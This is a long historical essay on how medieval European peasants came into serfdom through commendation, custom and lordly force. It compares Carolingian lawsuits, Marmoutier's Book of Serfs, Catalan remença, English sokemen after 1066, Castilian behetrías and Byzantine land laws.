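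The abbey's advocate and provost replied that the dues had been the same for thirty years. They produced a survey of 802, in which the tenants of the estate had declared on oath what each holding owed. Questioned by the king's court, the men admitted that the survey was accurate and that they had paid those dues. The court ordered them to pay the same dues every year and gave the abbey a written record of the decision for future use.

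Nelson, in *England and the Continent in the Ninth Century*, thinks the men had counted the years and hurried to bring their case before thirty had passed. The idea is attractive, but the judgment does not mention it. The court relied on the sworn survey and on the men's admission that they had been paying "for a period of years". It did not rely on the abbey's claim about thirty years, which the survey could not prove because it was only about 26 years old. If the abbey had raised the dues before 802, the tenants had lost most of their case when they or their fathers swore to the new figures.

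In 861, 23 men and 18 women from Mitry, a village near Paris, went to the palace of Compiègne to dispute their status before Charles the Bald. Ten of the women brought their children. The villagers said that they were coloni of the abbey of Saint-Denis and that the abbey was trying to force them into a lower kind of service. The abbey's estate manager and the mayor of Mitry answered that the villagers were *servi* and had done more work than coloni would have owed, and they brought 23 coloni to support this claim. The court found for the abbey and ordered the villagers to perform the service it demanded.

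The abbey's argument was dangerous for any dependent family, because giving in to demands for extra work could create evidence that they were unfree. If the people of Mitry had given in earlier, they could say that the abbey had forced them, but they would have needed witnesses, and the neighbours who came to court sided with the abbey. Nelson thinks the abbey exploited a division within the village. The 23 coloni may have wanted to preserve their higher status. The boundary between the two groups was not always so clear, and at Cormery in the same period some serfs held land on the terms of coloni.

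Peasants elsewhere understood how this kind of proof worked. At Limonta in northern Italy, tenants of the monastery of Sant'Ambrogio in Milan claimed to hold their farms on the terms of freedmen, and insisted that neither they nor their ancestors had ever picked or pressed the monastery's olives or carried the oil. Successive generations contested the monastery's demands, which suggests they thought it dangerous to let even one new duty go unchallenged.

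Peasants did sometimes win. The *servi* of Berndorf in Bavaria complained repeatedly to the bishop of Regensburg that the abbot who had acquired them in an exchange was treating them badly. A year after the Antoigné judgment, the bishop came to the village with his followers, and he and the abbot agreed to reverse the exchange. But the *servi* had the bishop's support, and they had asked for their old lord back, not for freedom.

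### Lords who never died

Most of these disputes involved churches, partly because churches kept the records and partly because they had stronger reasons than lay lords to hold on to dependants. Esders (2021), in *‘Because their patron never dies’*, traces these reasons to the law of church property. Roman emperors ruled in 470 and 535 that churches could not normally give their property away, since they held it in trust for God. Bishops applied this principle to people as well as land.

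In 633, a council of Spanish bishops at Toledo set rules for freeing church slaves. A bishop who freed a slave outright was giving away church property, so he had to give the church two slaves of equal worth, bought with his own money. If he didn't, his successor could take the freed person back. If the church kept its claim, the freed slave and all his descendants stayed under its patronage permanently, "because their patron never dies". They had to promise before the bishop never to leave, and they could lose their freedom if they disobeyed. Carolingian churchmen copied these rules into their own collections, and the rules became standard church law.

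The rules were written for freed slaves, not for free people who had commended themselves. But from the Carolingian period some free people chose to enter a similar relationship with churches, especially in the Rhineland. By the twelfth and thirteenth centuries their status was well defined: they owed a yearly payment in wax for the church's candles, a fee when they married and another when they died. In return they did no physical labour, could inherit property and had their own court. Some could leave for a fixed sum. In some regions this status lasted until a decree by Napoleon in 1808. A hereditary tie to a church could therefore be fairly comfortable, and it gave a family some defence against other lords.

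Lay lords' claims were easier to divide. A document in Salmon's *Le livre des serfs de Marmoutier, Nr. 8* records that two brothers near the Loire jointly owned a serf named Rainald and his sister. One brother left his half to the abbey of Marmoutier when he was dying, and the other later gave his half too. In another case, a serf of Marmoutier married a dependent woman belonging to a man named Hugh, and they had four children. When Hugh died, his son claimed half of the children. Lay families divided their rights at each death and often gave some to a church, which had no heirs to divide them among.

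A church could also keep a lawsuit going for longer than its opponents could. The villagers of Rosny-sous-Bois, near Paris, contested the abbey of Sainte-Geneviève's claim that they were serfs, and defending themselves was expensive. According to *Are they serfs* (2021), 89 heads of families, probably the whole village, gave up in the mid-1220s. The case had lasted 47 years by the time the pope heard of its end in July 1226, so few of the adults who started it can still have been alive.

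### Attempts to keep a way out

Some rulers tried to stop voluntary service from becoming permanent. Under Aistulf's Lombard law of 755, thirty years' service did not bind a volunteer whose relatives were all free, even if he had gone on to serve the lord's sons or nephews. Aistulf said that holding such a man was against God's command.

The condition about relatives helped the volunteer himself more than his descendants. He could point to free parents and brothers. His grandson would have had to show that his father and grandfather were free even though both had spent their lives in service, which the lord could use as evidence that they were unfree. The law also required the facts to be clear, and they would have become less clear as witnesses died.

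In Visigothic Spain, an older rule held that anyone who chose slavery did not deserve to be free. King Ervig softened it by allowing a person who had sold himself, or his family, to repay the price. He then became fully free rather than a freedman, which mattered for his children because freedmen were increasingly passing their duties on to the next generation. But someone who had sold himself because he was poor had usually spent the money, and he no longer controlled the labour with which he might have earned more.

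Charles the Bald issued his rules on redeeming people sold during famine in the Edict of Pîtres of 864, three years after he decided the Mitry case. He found little to guide him in Frankish law, so he drew on the book of Leviticus and on a Roman rule about parents who sold their children. He answered buyers who wanted to keep them for ever with a passage from the First Letter of John about refusing help to a brother in need.

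In the same edict, Charles showed less sympathy for peasants who had moved inland from the lower Seine and married there. He declared their marriages void, and Nelson presumes he did so because their lords had not given permission. Lords cared about such marriages partly because they affected who could claim the children.

It is hard to say how often these laws worked. A Frankish church council mentioned people buying themselves back, so some succeeded. But each law left it to the dependant to find witnesses or raise money, and the chances of success were best soon after the agreement and poorest for the children and grandchildren. The surviving judgments from Antoigné, Courtisols and Mitry do not show a court checking whether a family's dependence began with a voluntary agreement that the family might have been entitled to end.

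### The Book of Serfs

By the eleventh century, some agreements settled the children's status from the start. Around 1070 the monks of Marmoutier began copying documents about their unfree dependants into the Book of Serfs. Ó Súilleabháin translates six of them in *The Liber de Servis of Marmoutier*, including two of the 65 in which people gave themselves to the abbey as serfs. The new serf usually placed four pennies on his head, and a monk or the abbot accepted them. Unfree dependants paid the same sum every year to acknowledge their status.

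Hildgod, who was from a free family and already served in the abbey's household, gave himself to the abbey out of fear of God because he had nothing more valuable to offer. He hung a rope around his neck. The document also binds all the children who would be born to him. Tetbald, nicknamed Baro, and his wife Guitburgis came with two sons and gave up all their offspring "born or to be born" (Salmon, *Le livre des serfs de Marmoutier*, Nr. 27). The English manumission had used almost the same phrase to free children.

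The monks applied this principle even to people they released. They freed a serf named Raoul so that he could become a cleric, since the church did not ordain the unfree. He still had to serve them, and if he married, his children and all their descendants would belong to the abbey.

Parents may have accepted these clauses partly for their children's sake, since a family that belonged to the abbey could expect to keep its holding or house from one generation to the next. Bertran Agnellus became a serf with his wife and son, and promised that all their descendants would be serfs too, in return for permission to buy a house in the settlement beside the monastery. His son lost his free status but could hope to inherit the house. Nelson, following Barthélemy's work on Marmoutier, sees the gifts by married couples as a way to secure such expectations.

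Historians once read the 65 gifts as evidence that large numbers of free peasants were becoming serfs. According to *Marc Bloch, historian of servitude*, Bloch had argued that most serfs descended from legally free people whom lords had pressed by "promise or threat". Barthélemy found skilled workers and officials among the givers at Marmoutier, and described them as bargaining hard and accepting serfdom in return for a career. Richard Southern had similarly argued in 1953 that these people were not especially miserable but wanted a more lasting tie to a landlord.

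The small number of gifts supports Barthélemy's account. Most of the documents date from 1032 to 1084, with additions up to 1097, so the abbey received on average only about one such gift a year. Even if the monks failed to record some, this does not look like the collapse of a whole class. Bertran's house and Hildgod's place in the household also fit his account. Rio accepts much of it, but she points out that elsewhere many people who gave themselves went on farming land they had handed over, so the pattern at Marmoutier may not be typical.

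But not everyone became a serf of Marmoutier willingly. Gandelbert, a man from Vendôme who the monks said had earlier become their serf, denied that he belonged to them. The prior seized him and kept him in prison for a long time, until he confessed. Gandelbert and his wife Girberga, who had become unfree through an earlier marriage to one of the abbey's serfs, then had to place the four pennies on their heads in front of witnesses. Without the account of his denial and imprisonment, the ceremony would look much like Hildgod's.

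Barthélemy's account also explains the first generation better than the second. A man who became a serf in exchange for a post bound all his children, but at most one of them could succeed him as the abbey's cook or mayor. The others inherited his status without the advantage he had gained by accepting it. Some of the disputes in the Book of Serfs are about the terms on which the second generation was to live.

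## How much serfdom came from agreement and how much from force

Marmoutier's Book of Serfs records that Hildgod gave himself to the monks, while Gandelbert submitted only after a long time in their prison. Most serfs of 1200 appear in no record that detailed, so historians must infer how their families became unfree. Some families had commended themselves to a lord. Others descended from late Roman coloni or from slaves whose owners had given them holdings. Many lived near a castle whose lord had imposed dues on the whole district.

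### Whose ancestors were free

Marc Bloch and Leo Verriest, who disagreed about how to recognise a serf, also disagreed about where serfs came from. *Marc Bloch, historian of servitude* sets out both views. Bloch thought that by about 1200 most people under a lord's authority were serfs, and that only a few of them descended from early medieval slaves. Verriest thought there were very few serfs, all descended from Carolingian slaves through their mothers.

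Each answer depends largely on whom the historian counted as a serf. Verriest counted only people whom the charters call *servi* or *homines de corpore* ("men of the body", meaning personal dependants). Slaves' descendants could easily have made up all of this small group, but they could hardly have made up Bloch's much larger one, because slaves are only a minority of the tenants in the ninth-century estate surveys. Marriages between people of different status would have increased their share where children took the lower status, as at Reims, but many places followed a different rule.

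Bloch's free majority does not show how many people became serfs through commendation either. Besides small owners of allods, he counted coloni, freed slaves and the half-free people called *lites* as legally free. Many of these families had depended on a lord for generations. Bloch thought most of them became serfs "without any special agreements", as violence and long custom weakened their position.

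Some serfdom grew out of slavery. Owners who settled slaves on farms often freed them but kept a claim to their obedience and service, so a slave's grandchildren might be legally free but still unable to leave. Small groups of slaves (*servi*) remained in northern Europe into the thirteenth century. In England, they made up about nine per cent of the rural people recorded in Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086.

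Verso's *The feudal synthesis*, an extract from the historian Perry Anderson, traces serfdom to both the Roman colonus and the "quasi-coercive" commendation of free Germanic peasants to warriors. The coloni may well have contributed, but historians cannot trace their families far enough to show how much. The term "quasi-coercive" fits the farmers of 811 well, since they gave up their land because officials kept sending them to war.

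### How castle lordship worked

Castle lords did not need anyone's agreement. Wickham, in *The 'feudal revolution' and the origins of Italian city communes*, contrasts them with the great nobles of Charlemagne's time, who owned dozens of estates and did not need to control peasants closely. In eleventh-century France, some castle lords came from the younger branches of noble families, others had been fighters in a count's following, and a few came from rich peasant families. These lords held little beyond the land around their castles, so they had to get more out of it.

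The lord had soldiers and held the local court, which gave him authority over everyone in the district, including other lords' tenants and farmers who owned their land. If a farmer refused a demand, the lord could judge the case himself and send his men to collect. Lords used this power to take tolls and payments for the use of woods, and to make people build and guard their castles. Because these dues came with the right to govern, farmers owed them even on allods, the land they owned outright.

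Some lords started with much less than the right to hold a court. In northern Italy, vassals of the archbishop of Milan had the right to collect tithes in certain places, and they often expanded it into general power over the inhabitants.

Bonnassie shows how dues of this kind could become signs of serfdom. In Catalonia, lords were taking compulsory bequests from dead peasants' goods by the 1050s, and by 1067 they were charging peasants who presented a future husband or wife to them. These demands closely resemble mainmorte and the control of marriage, which Bloch used to identify serfs. In a charter of 1063, the donors gave away two men, both called Arnal, together with their service. In 1087 other donors gave away three peasants with their houses and their "allods", although these families had by then lost the right that the word described.

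Lords could also impose something that looked like commendation. In 1045 or 1046, Alamany de Cervelló and his wife Sicards described the peasants under their castle as men of their homage, the act by which a person became a lord's "man". Where a lord could demand homage from a whole district, a record of homage does not show that a peasant had chosen his lord.

In Champagne, custom put the burden of proof on the peasant. A man living under a lord's power could not call himself free unless he had a letter or privilege from the lord. A farmer whose ancestors had never agreed to anything would have had no such document.

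Some communities won limits on what a lord could do. In 1058 the abbot of Nonantola, near Modena, granted the inhabitants a charter with a single clause, which forbade the abbey's agents to beat them without a judgment according to custom.

### The dispute over the year 1000

West, in *Reframing the Feudal Revolution*, describes how Georges Duby argued for a sudden change in a 1953 study based mainly on evidence from Burgundy. Duby argued that the break-up of the Carolingian empire around 900 had relatively little effect on wider society, and that the great change came around 1000, when castle lords took over the king's judicial powers and paid little attention to who was free and who was not. Historians came to call this the feudal revolution. Bonnassie found a similar break in Catalonia. He also cites studies of Provence, the Auvergne and the country around Rome, where older institutions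 survived late and then collapsed, often within a generation.

Dominique Barthélemy replied that these historians had read the monasteries' charters naively and built too much on a few words, especially *servus* and *miles* (a knight). He argued that monks had begun to write about long-standing practices that Carolingian documents had hidden. He called this a "feudal revelation" and placed the more important changes around 900 and 1100. Stephen White, who studies medieval disputes, goes further and argues that people settled conflicts in much the same way before and after 1000, whatever writers of the time said about order and violence. He distrusts the search for turning points.

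Barthélemy is right that words are poor evidence, since southern French charters dropped *servus* while people went on using it in speech. Rio's observation that charters become much more detailed after 1060 also supports him, because gifts of peasants begin to appear in Catalonia at about that time. But fuller records cannot easily explain why dues rose. Some Catalan lords were taking a quarter or even half of the harvest from peasants who would earlier have owed an eleventh.

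The evidence for violence is harder to judge. In 1062 a Catalan castle lord cut off the foot of a peasant who belonged to the abbey of Sant Cugat. Bonnassie points out that such cases normally reached the archives only when the victim belonged to another lord, because nobody complained on behalf of a lord's own peasants. If so, the surviving cases understate the violence. But the Carolingian records have the same gap, so the surviving cases cannot show that violence had increased.

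Italy is a better test, because public courts there left hundreds of records well into the eleventh century. In Tuscany, Wickham finds hardly any sign of lords with this kind of power over a district before 1080. Then the war between the emperor Henry IV and Pope Gregory VII broke up the kingdom, and references to such powers multiplied. Around 1100 the peasants of Casciavola appealed to the city of Pisa against their local lords, complaining that "all power lost its strength, and justice died". Tuscan documents are plentiful both before and after 1080, so a change in record-keeping is not enough to explain the difference. Wickham accepts White's criticism of Duby's work on the courts around Mâcon, but does not think it applies to Italy.

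Wickham concludes that powerful men had always dominated their neighbours, but that Carolingian and other lawmakers had treated much of this domination as illegal. It became the law after 1000 in parts of France and around 1100 in Italy. The poor men of 811 could complain to the emperor that his officials were abusing their powers, but a castle lord's peasants often had to bring a complaint about him to his own court.

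Charles West tries to get past the dispute by starting from the ninth century. In his study of the region between the rivers Marne and Moselle from about 800 to 1100, he agrees with Duby that society changed radically, but he attributes the change to the long-term effects of the Carolingians' own reforms, which had made social relations more formal. Local powers became so clearly defined that lords could treat them as property and transfer them whole or in pieces. West offers this as one possible reading of the evidence. Wickham largely accepts it for France, but for Italy he gives more weight to the collapse of the kingdom.

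West's account also helps explain why the origin of a due stopped mattering. Someone who bought a share in a lordship bought the right to collect what its people were paying, and had little reason to ask whether their grandparents had agreed to pay it.

### How villagers lost their place in the assemblies

In *The Inheritance of Rome*, Wickham dates the decline of the free peasantry to between 800 and 1000, earlier than Duby did. He calls it the "caging of the peasantry". Palaima (2009), in *Book of the week*, explains that the phrase translates *encellulement*, a French term for the confinement of country people within small local units of power. Wickham's evidence includes the layout of excavated villages. He thinks peasants under the Carolingians had some hope of protection because local lords still had to take the king into account.

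Santos Salazar (2011), in a review of *The Inheritance of Rome*, sets out the political side of this argument. In the ninth century, leading villagers still regularly took part in public assemblies. As royal power weakened, the families of counts made their offices hereditary, fortified their property and gathered armed followers. Bishops and abbots had begun to build similar local power some decades earlier. Usually the change was gradual, but lords and their soldiers came to control the assemblies, and leading villagers seldom took part any more. In the Christian kingdoms of northern Spain, which lay outside the Carolingian empire, village leaders were better armed and kept more political influence.

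On this account, free peasants could lose their independence without making an agreement or suffering an attack. Free status was valuable because neighbours could testify to it and a court would uphold it, so once a lord controlled the court, a farmer might still be free in law but have nowhere to prove it.

In *A peasantry in search of a lord and protector*, a review of Wickham's previous book, which covers 400 to 800, Abulafia (2006) says he thinks Wickham makes too much of coercion. When central authority broke down, he argues, even free peasants looked for a lord to protect them against other predators. He is right that these peasants made a choice, and such choices were common in the history of commendation. But a peasant who chose one lord to escape another could no longer choose to have none. Wickham himself, in a passage Abulafia quotes, allowed that peasants often accepted aristocrats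 "for fear of worse". The two historians disagree mainly about whether to call this agreement, and less about what happened.

### Catalonia

In Catalonia, historians can follow peasants from freedom into serfdom and out again. Freedman's *Peasant Servitude in the Thirteenth Century* begins with the settlers who brought newly conquered land under cultivation in the ninth and tenth centuries, in the area later known as Old Catalonia. These settlers typically paid a lord the *tasca*, an eleventh of the harvest, and could leave for another farm when they liked. The counts' unusually effective public courts protected them.

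In the eleventh century, the conquest of Muslim territory stalled while the population grew, so peasants had fewer new farms to move to. Between 1020 and 1060 the nobles also revolted, which damaged the counts' government and left the courts unable to protect small farmers. Nobles with castles then forced many peasants to accept the much higher rents.

Bonnassie thinks that lords had bound many peasants to the soil by 1150. Freedman accepts this for some areas, such as the Alt Urgell, but finds that in most of Old Catalonia peasants still owed the tasca and bought and sold land freely. The Usatges, the law book of Barcelona, has no rules tying peasants to their land. Some eleventh- and twelfth-century tenants did promise to live on a holding for life, but they did not bind their descendants, and Freedman thinks that a tenant who broke his promise probably just lost the holding. Freedman has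 better evidence on the right to leave, but Bonnassie's evidence shows that peasants who still had that right could be under heavy pressure.

Protection became a route into serfdom in the late twelfth century. Around the town of Vic, lords had been offering peasants protection in return for a payment, even on land the lords did not own. The Templars and Hospitallers, two orders of religious knights, began to do the same. In Freedman's examples from 1178 to 1193, the peasant only paid. In those from 1208 to 1237, which include servile commendation, the peasant also had to become the order's man and promise not to leave the land. This is close to the bargain textbooks describe, but it happened about two centuries later than they suggest.

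In thirteenth-century charters, peasants acknowledged that their bodies and goods belonged to the lord, gave up any right to take refuge elsewhere and bound their descendants to the land. Freedman links the growing number of these charters partly to the revival of Roman law, which made lords and lawyers pay more attention to personal status. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better documentation, as Barthélemy argues for France. But the renunciation of refuge and the regular practice of paying to leave were new.

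Roman law made it hard for a free person to commend himself into servitude, but around 1250 the jurist Pere Albert argued that a written document could at least lower his status somewhat. Later lawyers borrowed the Roman word *adscripticius*, which had meant a registered colonus, and wrongly explained it as someone who had reduced his own freedom by a written agreement. Catalan peasants thus acquired a legal label from the colonate, although they did not descend from coloni. The legal historian Eduardo de Hinojosa had traced their serfdom to Roman and Visigothic institutions, but Freedman rejects this because the free settlement of the ninth and tenth centuries came between those institutions and the later serfdom.

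Lawyers also claimed that lords had a right to mistreat their peasants, meaning that lords could seize them or their goods and imprison them without answering to a public court. They traced this right to an assembly at Cervera in 1202, though Freedman doubts that we know what the assembly decided. In 1283 an assembly at Barcelona banned peasants from taking refuge on royal land, or severely restricted it, and lawyers treated this as the legal basis for tying some peasants to their farms.

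The signs of unfreedom changed too, as three charters for the town of Àger show. The first, in 1048, granted the townspeople liberties, which their lords then violated by imposing arbitrary levies. The second, in 1094, abolished those levies. By the third, in 1228, the townspeople wanted exemption from the "bad customs" (*mals usos*), which had become the usual mark of a serf. These allowed a lord, for example, to claim part of the goods of a peasant who died without a will or without children.

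Catalan serfs could buy their freedom, and the payment, called *remença*, gave the group its name. They revolted in the fifteenth century. In 1486 King Ferdinand II abolished the "bad customs" and the lords' right to mistreat them, but the peasants had to compensate their lords.

Catalan peasants were at their freest in the ninth and tenth centuries, when they lived on an exposed frontier and the Carolingian empire was falling apart. Freedman (1991), in *The free peasants of the ninth to eleventh centuries*, uses this as evidence against the view that invasions drove peasants to seek lords. He argues that the disorder had cleared away the great estates and given small farmers an opportunity. Peasants became legally tied to the land in the thirteenth century, under relatively strong and centralised government.

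Danger still mattered in Catalonia, but by the eleventh century it came mainly from local nobles. Evidence from one frontier region cannot establish what happened on the Seine or the Loire, where Vikings attacked villages far inland and farmers had no empty land to move to. Catalonia does show that peasants could live under the threat of invasion for generations without becoming serfs, and that strong government did not keep them free.

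### The share due to commendation

The importance of commendation varied by region. Around Tours, too few people are recorded as giving themselves to the abbey of Marmoutier to account for a large class of serfs, unless lay lords were receiving far more.

In the Mâconnais, the country around Mâcon, commendation was one of several sources of serfdom. Duby found that by the early eleventh century lords were taking control of the allods of free men who had commended themselves, as they did with the land of serfs. By about 1100, he saw no difference between a hereditary serf and a formerly free man under a castle lord's power.

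Around Namur, in what is now Belgium, the historian Léopold Genicot found small groups of *servi* who very probably descended from the unfree households of the early Middle Ages. Lords had imposed castle dues on most of the other villagers, often by force. Genicot did not call these villagers serfs, although a charter of 1243 describes their dues as "servitudes". Commendation played a minor part in serfdom around Namur whether or not these villagers are counted as serfs, because most serfs were the product of force if they are included and the descendants of slaves if they are not.

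In Charlemagne's day, people in Italy sold or gave themselves into servitude often enough that he annulled all the documents by which people there had sold themselves and their families, though he did not try to do the same in Francia. After 1080, lords gained power over many more people by controlling districts than they could have gained through individual agreements. But not everyone who owed dues to an Italian castle lord was a serf, so this comparison does not show how Italian serfdom began.

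Written agreements are most plentiful in Catalonia. In 1231 the notaries of Vic registered 8 commendations, 13 recognitions, in which a peasant acknowledged that he already belonged to a lord, and 12 redemptions, in which a peasant bought his release. The recognitions do not show how the peasant came to belong to the lord, which could have been through his grandfather's agreement, long custom or a threat. The redemptions are ambiguous too, because some peasants bought their release to move to another lord. Freedman takes them as a sign that serfdom did not always bind people permanently or stop them from saving substantial sums.

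Calculating how much of Europe's serfdom came from agreement and how much from force would need records that never existed. A peasant who commended himself to a church might leave a charter, but a castle lord who imposed a new due on a village had no reason to write a document for each household. Historians would also have to decide how to classify a farmer who agreed to serve one lord because another was threatening him.

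Even with complete records, historians could not assign each serf a single origin, because people from different backgrounds married each other. At 25 years to a generation, a serf alive in 1200 had up to 256 ancestors living around the year 1000. They could easily have included slaves, farmers who had commended themselves, and people forced under a lord's control because they lived near his castle.

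## Where people kept the right to change lords

Some people who placed themselves under a lord could still leave him. Thousands of English farmers had this right in 1066, and so did whole villages in medieval Castile. Byzantine emperors tried to stop farmers from coming under the control of powerful neighbours. A few Pyrenean valleys were strong enough to make war and peace for themselves. People in England and Castile later lost much of this freedom, so these two cases also help show what it had depended on.

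### Commended men in England before 1066

For Domesday Book, royal officials asked who held each estate in 1086 and who had held it under King Edward, who died in January 1066. According to *Return from the Domesday Inquest (1086)*, they took sworn answers from local people, including the priest, the reeve and six villagers from each village. They also asked how many free men there were and how many sokemen, who were free peasants under a particular lord's jurisdiction, or soke.

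The entries for eastern England distinguish three ties. Commendation made someone a lord's man. Soke gave a lord the right to do justice, or at least to collect the fines. "Customs" were dues and services, such as a few pence a year, help at harvest, or keeping sheep in the lord's fold so that he got the manure. One lord might have all three over the same farmer, but they often belonged to different lords. Commendation was the weakest of the three, and many entries record that a lord had only the commendation.

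A commended man still gained legal protection. If he was charged with theft, his lord could swear to his good character, which in some cases meant a single ordeal instead of a triple one. The lord could also defend the man's title to his land, and anyone who killed the man owed compensation to the lord as well as to the family. A powerful lord could do this better, which is probably why so many small farmers had chosen an earl, an archbishop or the king. In return, the lord gained a supporter, though not necessarily any rent.

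Many of these farmers could "go with their lands to whatever lord they wished". A man called Tostig could do this even with land he leased from the church of Malmesbury. Others could sell their land, but the buyer took over the soke or services that went with it. In *The sokemen of the Southern Danelaw in the eleventh century*, Dodwell (1936) found that most sokemen and free men in eight counties between the Thames and the Welland could sell, though many near the East Anglian border faced restrictions.

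Because farmers had chosen their lords separately, neighbours often had different ones. Six sokemen at Orwell in Cambridgeshire had five lords between them, including the king and the archbishop of Canterbury. Dodwell, in *The Free Peasantry of East Anglia*, found that the free peasants of one village rarely all had the same lord, and that two lords sometimes shared one man's commendation. In one case the lords were three brothers, who had apparently inherited the commendation. A lord whose men were scattered could not easily control a whole village the way French castle lords did.

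This freedom let a farmer choose among lords, but seldom let him go without one. In the tenth century King Æthelstan ordered that lordless men find a lord if nobody could bring them to justice, and by 1066 almost every landholder seems to have had one. Nobody knows whether a farmer could leave just when his lord needed him. Many historians have taken the right to leave as a sign that the tie between lord and man was weak, but *Brought to Book*, a study of Anglo-Saxon lordship, treats this weakness as only apparent. It also describes the public courts through which tenth-century kings kept the peace, one for each shire and one for each hundred, a district within a shire. A free farmer could therefore turn to a public court as well as to his lord.

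### What the Conquest changed

Baxter and Lewis, in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, count 34,044 free peasant farmers with land worth £1 a year or less in 1066. By 1086 there were 3,209, a fall of 91 per cent. The surveyors now listed most of the others among the peasants on somebody else's estate, presumably because their condition had worsened.

The number of sokemen fell very unevenly. On Dodwell's count, Cambridgeshire had almost 890 in 1066 and at most 213 in 1086. In Bedfordshire the number fell from about 670 to about 110. The Bedfordshire hundred of Wixamtree kept only 7 of its 119, while nearby Stodden lost fewer than half. In neighbouring Northamptonshire she found no sign of a fall. Some sokemen may have held land in two villages, so these figures are more reliable for holdings than for people.

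Harrowden, Roxton and Wyboston in Bedfordshire had 14, 12 and 12 sokemen in 1066, and the same numbers of villeins in 1086. The villeins look like the same families under a new name. Fowler, an earlier historian of the county, warned that the match might show only how many households the land could support. That could explain a match in one village, but it is less convincing when the numbers agree exactly in several.

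The farmers' right to choose had depended on having lords to choose from, and William the Conqueror replaced almost all of them. By 1086, on Baxter and Lewis's figures, English landholders had about 8 per cent of the country's landed wealth. Under King Edward, commendation alone had not normally made a lord the owner of his man's land, but the new lords treated it as a claim to that land, so farmers could lose their farms because of the protector they had chosen. Robert Malet, a Norman lord in Suffolk, got 40 per cent of his estates by value from an Englishman called Eadric of Laxfield, and another 17 per cent from men who had commended themselves to Eadric.

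Not every new lord took over an old one's followers in this orderly way. Rights of lordship that had belonged to Eadric passed to 25 different lords. The historian Robin Fleming, whom Baxter and Lewis quote, sees much of the Norman settlement as private enterprise based on theft, intimidation and "the extension of protection".

New lords could also raise dues sharply. About 120 free men at Bergholt in Suffolk had each paid the reeve four pence a year, or roughly £2 in total. After the Conquest the sheriff's men demanded £15, and later £20. By 1086 a new official had restored the old rate, but few other communities got such relief.

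### Villeins and the king's courts

In 1086 "villein" (Latin *villanus*) meant little more than a villager, and villeins probably had better legal standing than they did later. The harsher meaning came from the royal courts. From the 1160s Henry II offered free tenants quick legal actions against anyone who put them off their land, including their own lord. A lord could defeat such an action by proving that the tenant was his villein. The king's judges left disputes over a villein's holding and services to the lord's own court.

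The reform helped free tenants, which made free status much more important and gave lords a reason to claim that tenants of uncertain status were unfree. As in Carolingian courts, a family's past dues, such as a payment for permission to marry off a daughter, could be used as evidence that it was unfree.

Tenants on some manors escaped the worst of this. If a manor had belonged to the king in 1066, its people could later use special royal writs against a lord who raised their services, even if the king had since given the manor away. In Domesday Book these manors look much like their neighbours. At Chesterton, near Cambridge, the surveyors found two villeins and some smaller tenants but no sokemen. Yet the people of Chesterton later had the legal rights of the king's sokemen, while many descendants of real sokemen on private manors became villeins.

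The two groups come close to a controlled comparison. They lived in the same county and did similar work, but the group that started better off ended up worse off. The main difference was that a royal court would hear only the other group. These protected tenants did not become entirely free, and lawyers called them "villein sokemen", but their lord could not raise their dues at will.

### The behetría villages of Castile

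A behetría was a Castilian village whose people could choose their lord. The usual explanation is that free settlers repopulated Castile, much as they did Catalonia, and many of their villages at first had no lord. As the nobles grew stronger, the villagers needed a protector, but they kept the right to pick one and to replace him.

Some villages could choose a lord from any family. Others had promised, under pressure from the nobles, to choose only from one lineage. This made the right much less useful, because villagers unhappy with their lord could turn only to his relatives, who had the same interest in keeping the family's dues high. Some villages gave up the choice and accepted one magnate as their permanent lord, hoping he would govern and protect them.

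By the middle of the fourteenth century, some nobles wanted to end the right to choose a lord everywhere. The historian Álvarez Borge describes how Juan Alfonso de Alburquerque, the favourite of King Pedro I, asked the king at an assembly in Valladolid in 1351 to divide the behetrías among the nobles who had hereditary claims in them. These nobles would then hold them as ordinary lordships. Juan Rodríguez de Sandoval, a powerful lord of behetrías who presumably expected to lose by the division, objected. The king ordered an inquiry instead, and his officials produced the survey of 1352, known as the *Becerro de las Behetrías*.

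The villagers were therefore lucky that the nobles disagreed. In Álvarez Borge's account it was a lord, not a village, who opposed the plan.

The survey also suggests that having several lords could be expensive. About 60 per cent of the places in one large area of Castile had more than one lord. In many behetrías, every household owed the same rent, even those with almost nothing. Villages under the king had a wider gap between rich and poor, but the behetrías may have been more equal only because their lords took so much that few peasants could get ahead. Several Castilian lords could collect from the same village, whereas English farmers who chose different lords each dealt mainly with their own.

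### Byzantine limits on buying from the poor

Tenth-century Byzantine emperors went further than the late Roman bans on patronage and restricted the sale of land itself. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Romanos I*, a law that Romanus Lecapenus issued in 922 gave relatives, joint owners and neighbours the first right to buy, in a fixed order. An outsider could buy only if none of them was able to. Anyone who acquired land illegally had to return it without compensation. Vasilief's history, on the website Elpenor, adds that the law also covered the holdings that supported soldiers. If a soldier's land had changed hands in the previous thirty years, the new holder had to return it.

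The famine of 927 to 928 exposed a weakness in these rules. After severe frosts, starving peasants sold their farms to the powerful at very low prices, sometimes for a little bread. The neighbours who had the first right to buy were presumably starving too.

In 934 Romanus issued a second law, in which he attacked the greed of the buyers. According to a summary by Brepols, which publishes an English translation of these laws, he declared that the empire's finances and army depended on a prosperous and stable rural population. Village communities were the basis of the tax system, and magnates were buying their way into them. Romanus also barred men who became monks from using this as a pretext to give village land to their monasteries, which were to receive a fair price in money instead.

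The laws had some effect, but probably less than the emperors wanted. The Foundation of the Hellenic World judges that officials applied the law of 934 less severely than its wording suggests, and Constantine VII had to legislate again. Romanus himself complained in 934 that the powerful were still buying village land, which is better evidence that the earlier law fell short than the repeated legislation alone. Historians do not know how much of this land the magnates already held in 922, so they cannot measure how far the laws slowed their purchases.

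Basil II was much tougher. Until 996 a magnate who had seized peasant land illegally could keep it if he held it for forty years. Vasilief explains that Basil abolished this limit because the powerful had been using gifts and influence to hold on until the term ran out. On Elpenor, Vasilief tells how Philocales, who was born a poor peasant, rose to high rank, seized his own village and renamed it. Basil had his splendid buildings razed and returned the land to the poor. Basil also confined Maleinus, a great landowner, to the capital and later confiscated his estates, but because he suspected a rival. Farmers gained most from the law when the emperor had his own reasons to fear the magnates.

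Later emperors were more willing to share power with the landowners. Vasilief describes grants that kept state officials off an estate and let its holder collect the state's revenue there. The earliest known charter of this kind dates from 1045, half a century after Basil's law.

These laws protected a farmer's land better than his freedom to decide for himself. If he badly needed to sell, the only people with grain might be legally barred from buying his land. He also could not legally choose a protector, because the emperor wanted farmers to depend on him alone.

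### Valleys that made their own treaties

In the high Pyrenees, lords had to deal with whole valleys. According to tradition, the people of Aspe, in Béarn, took hostages before they let their own lord enter. The evidence for this custom is much weaker than the evidence for the valleys' wars and treaties, which suggest similar strength.

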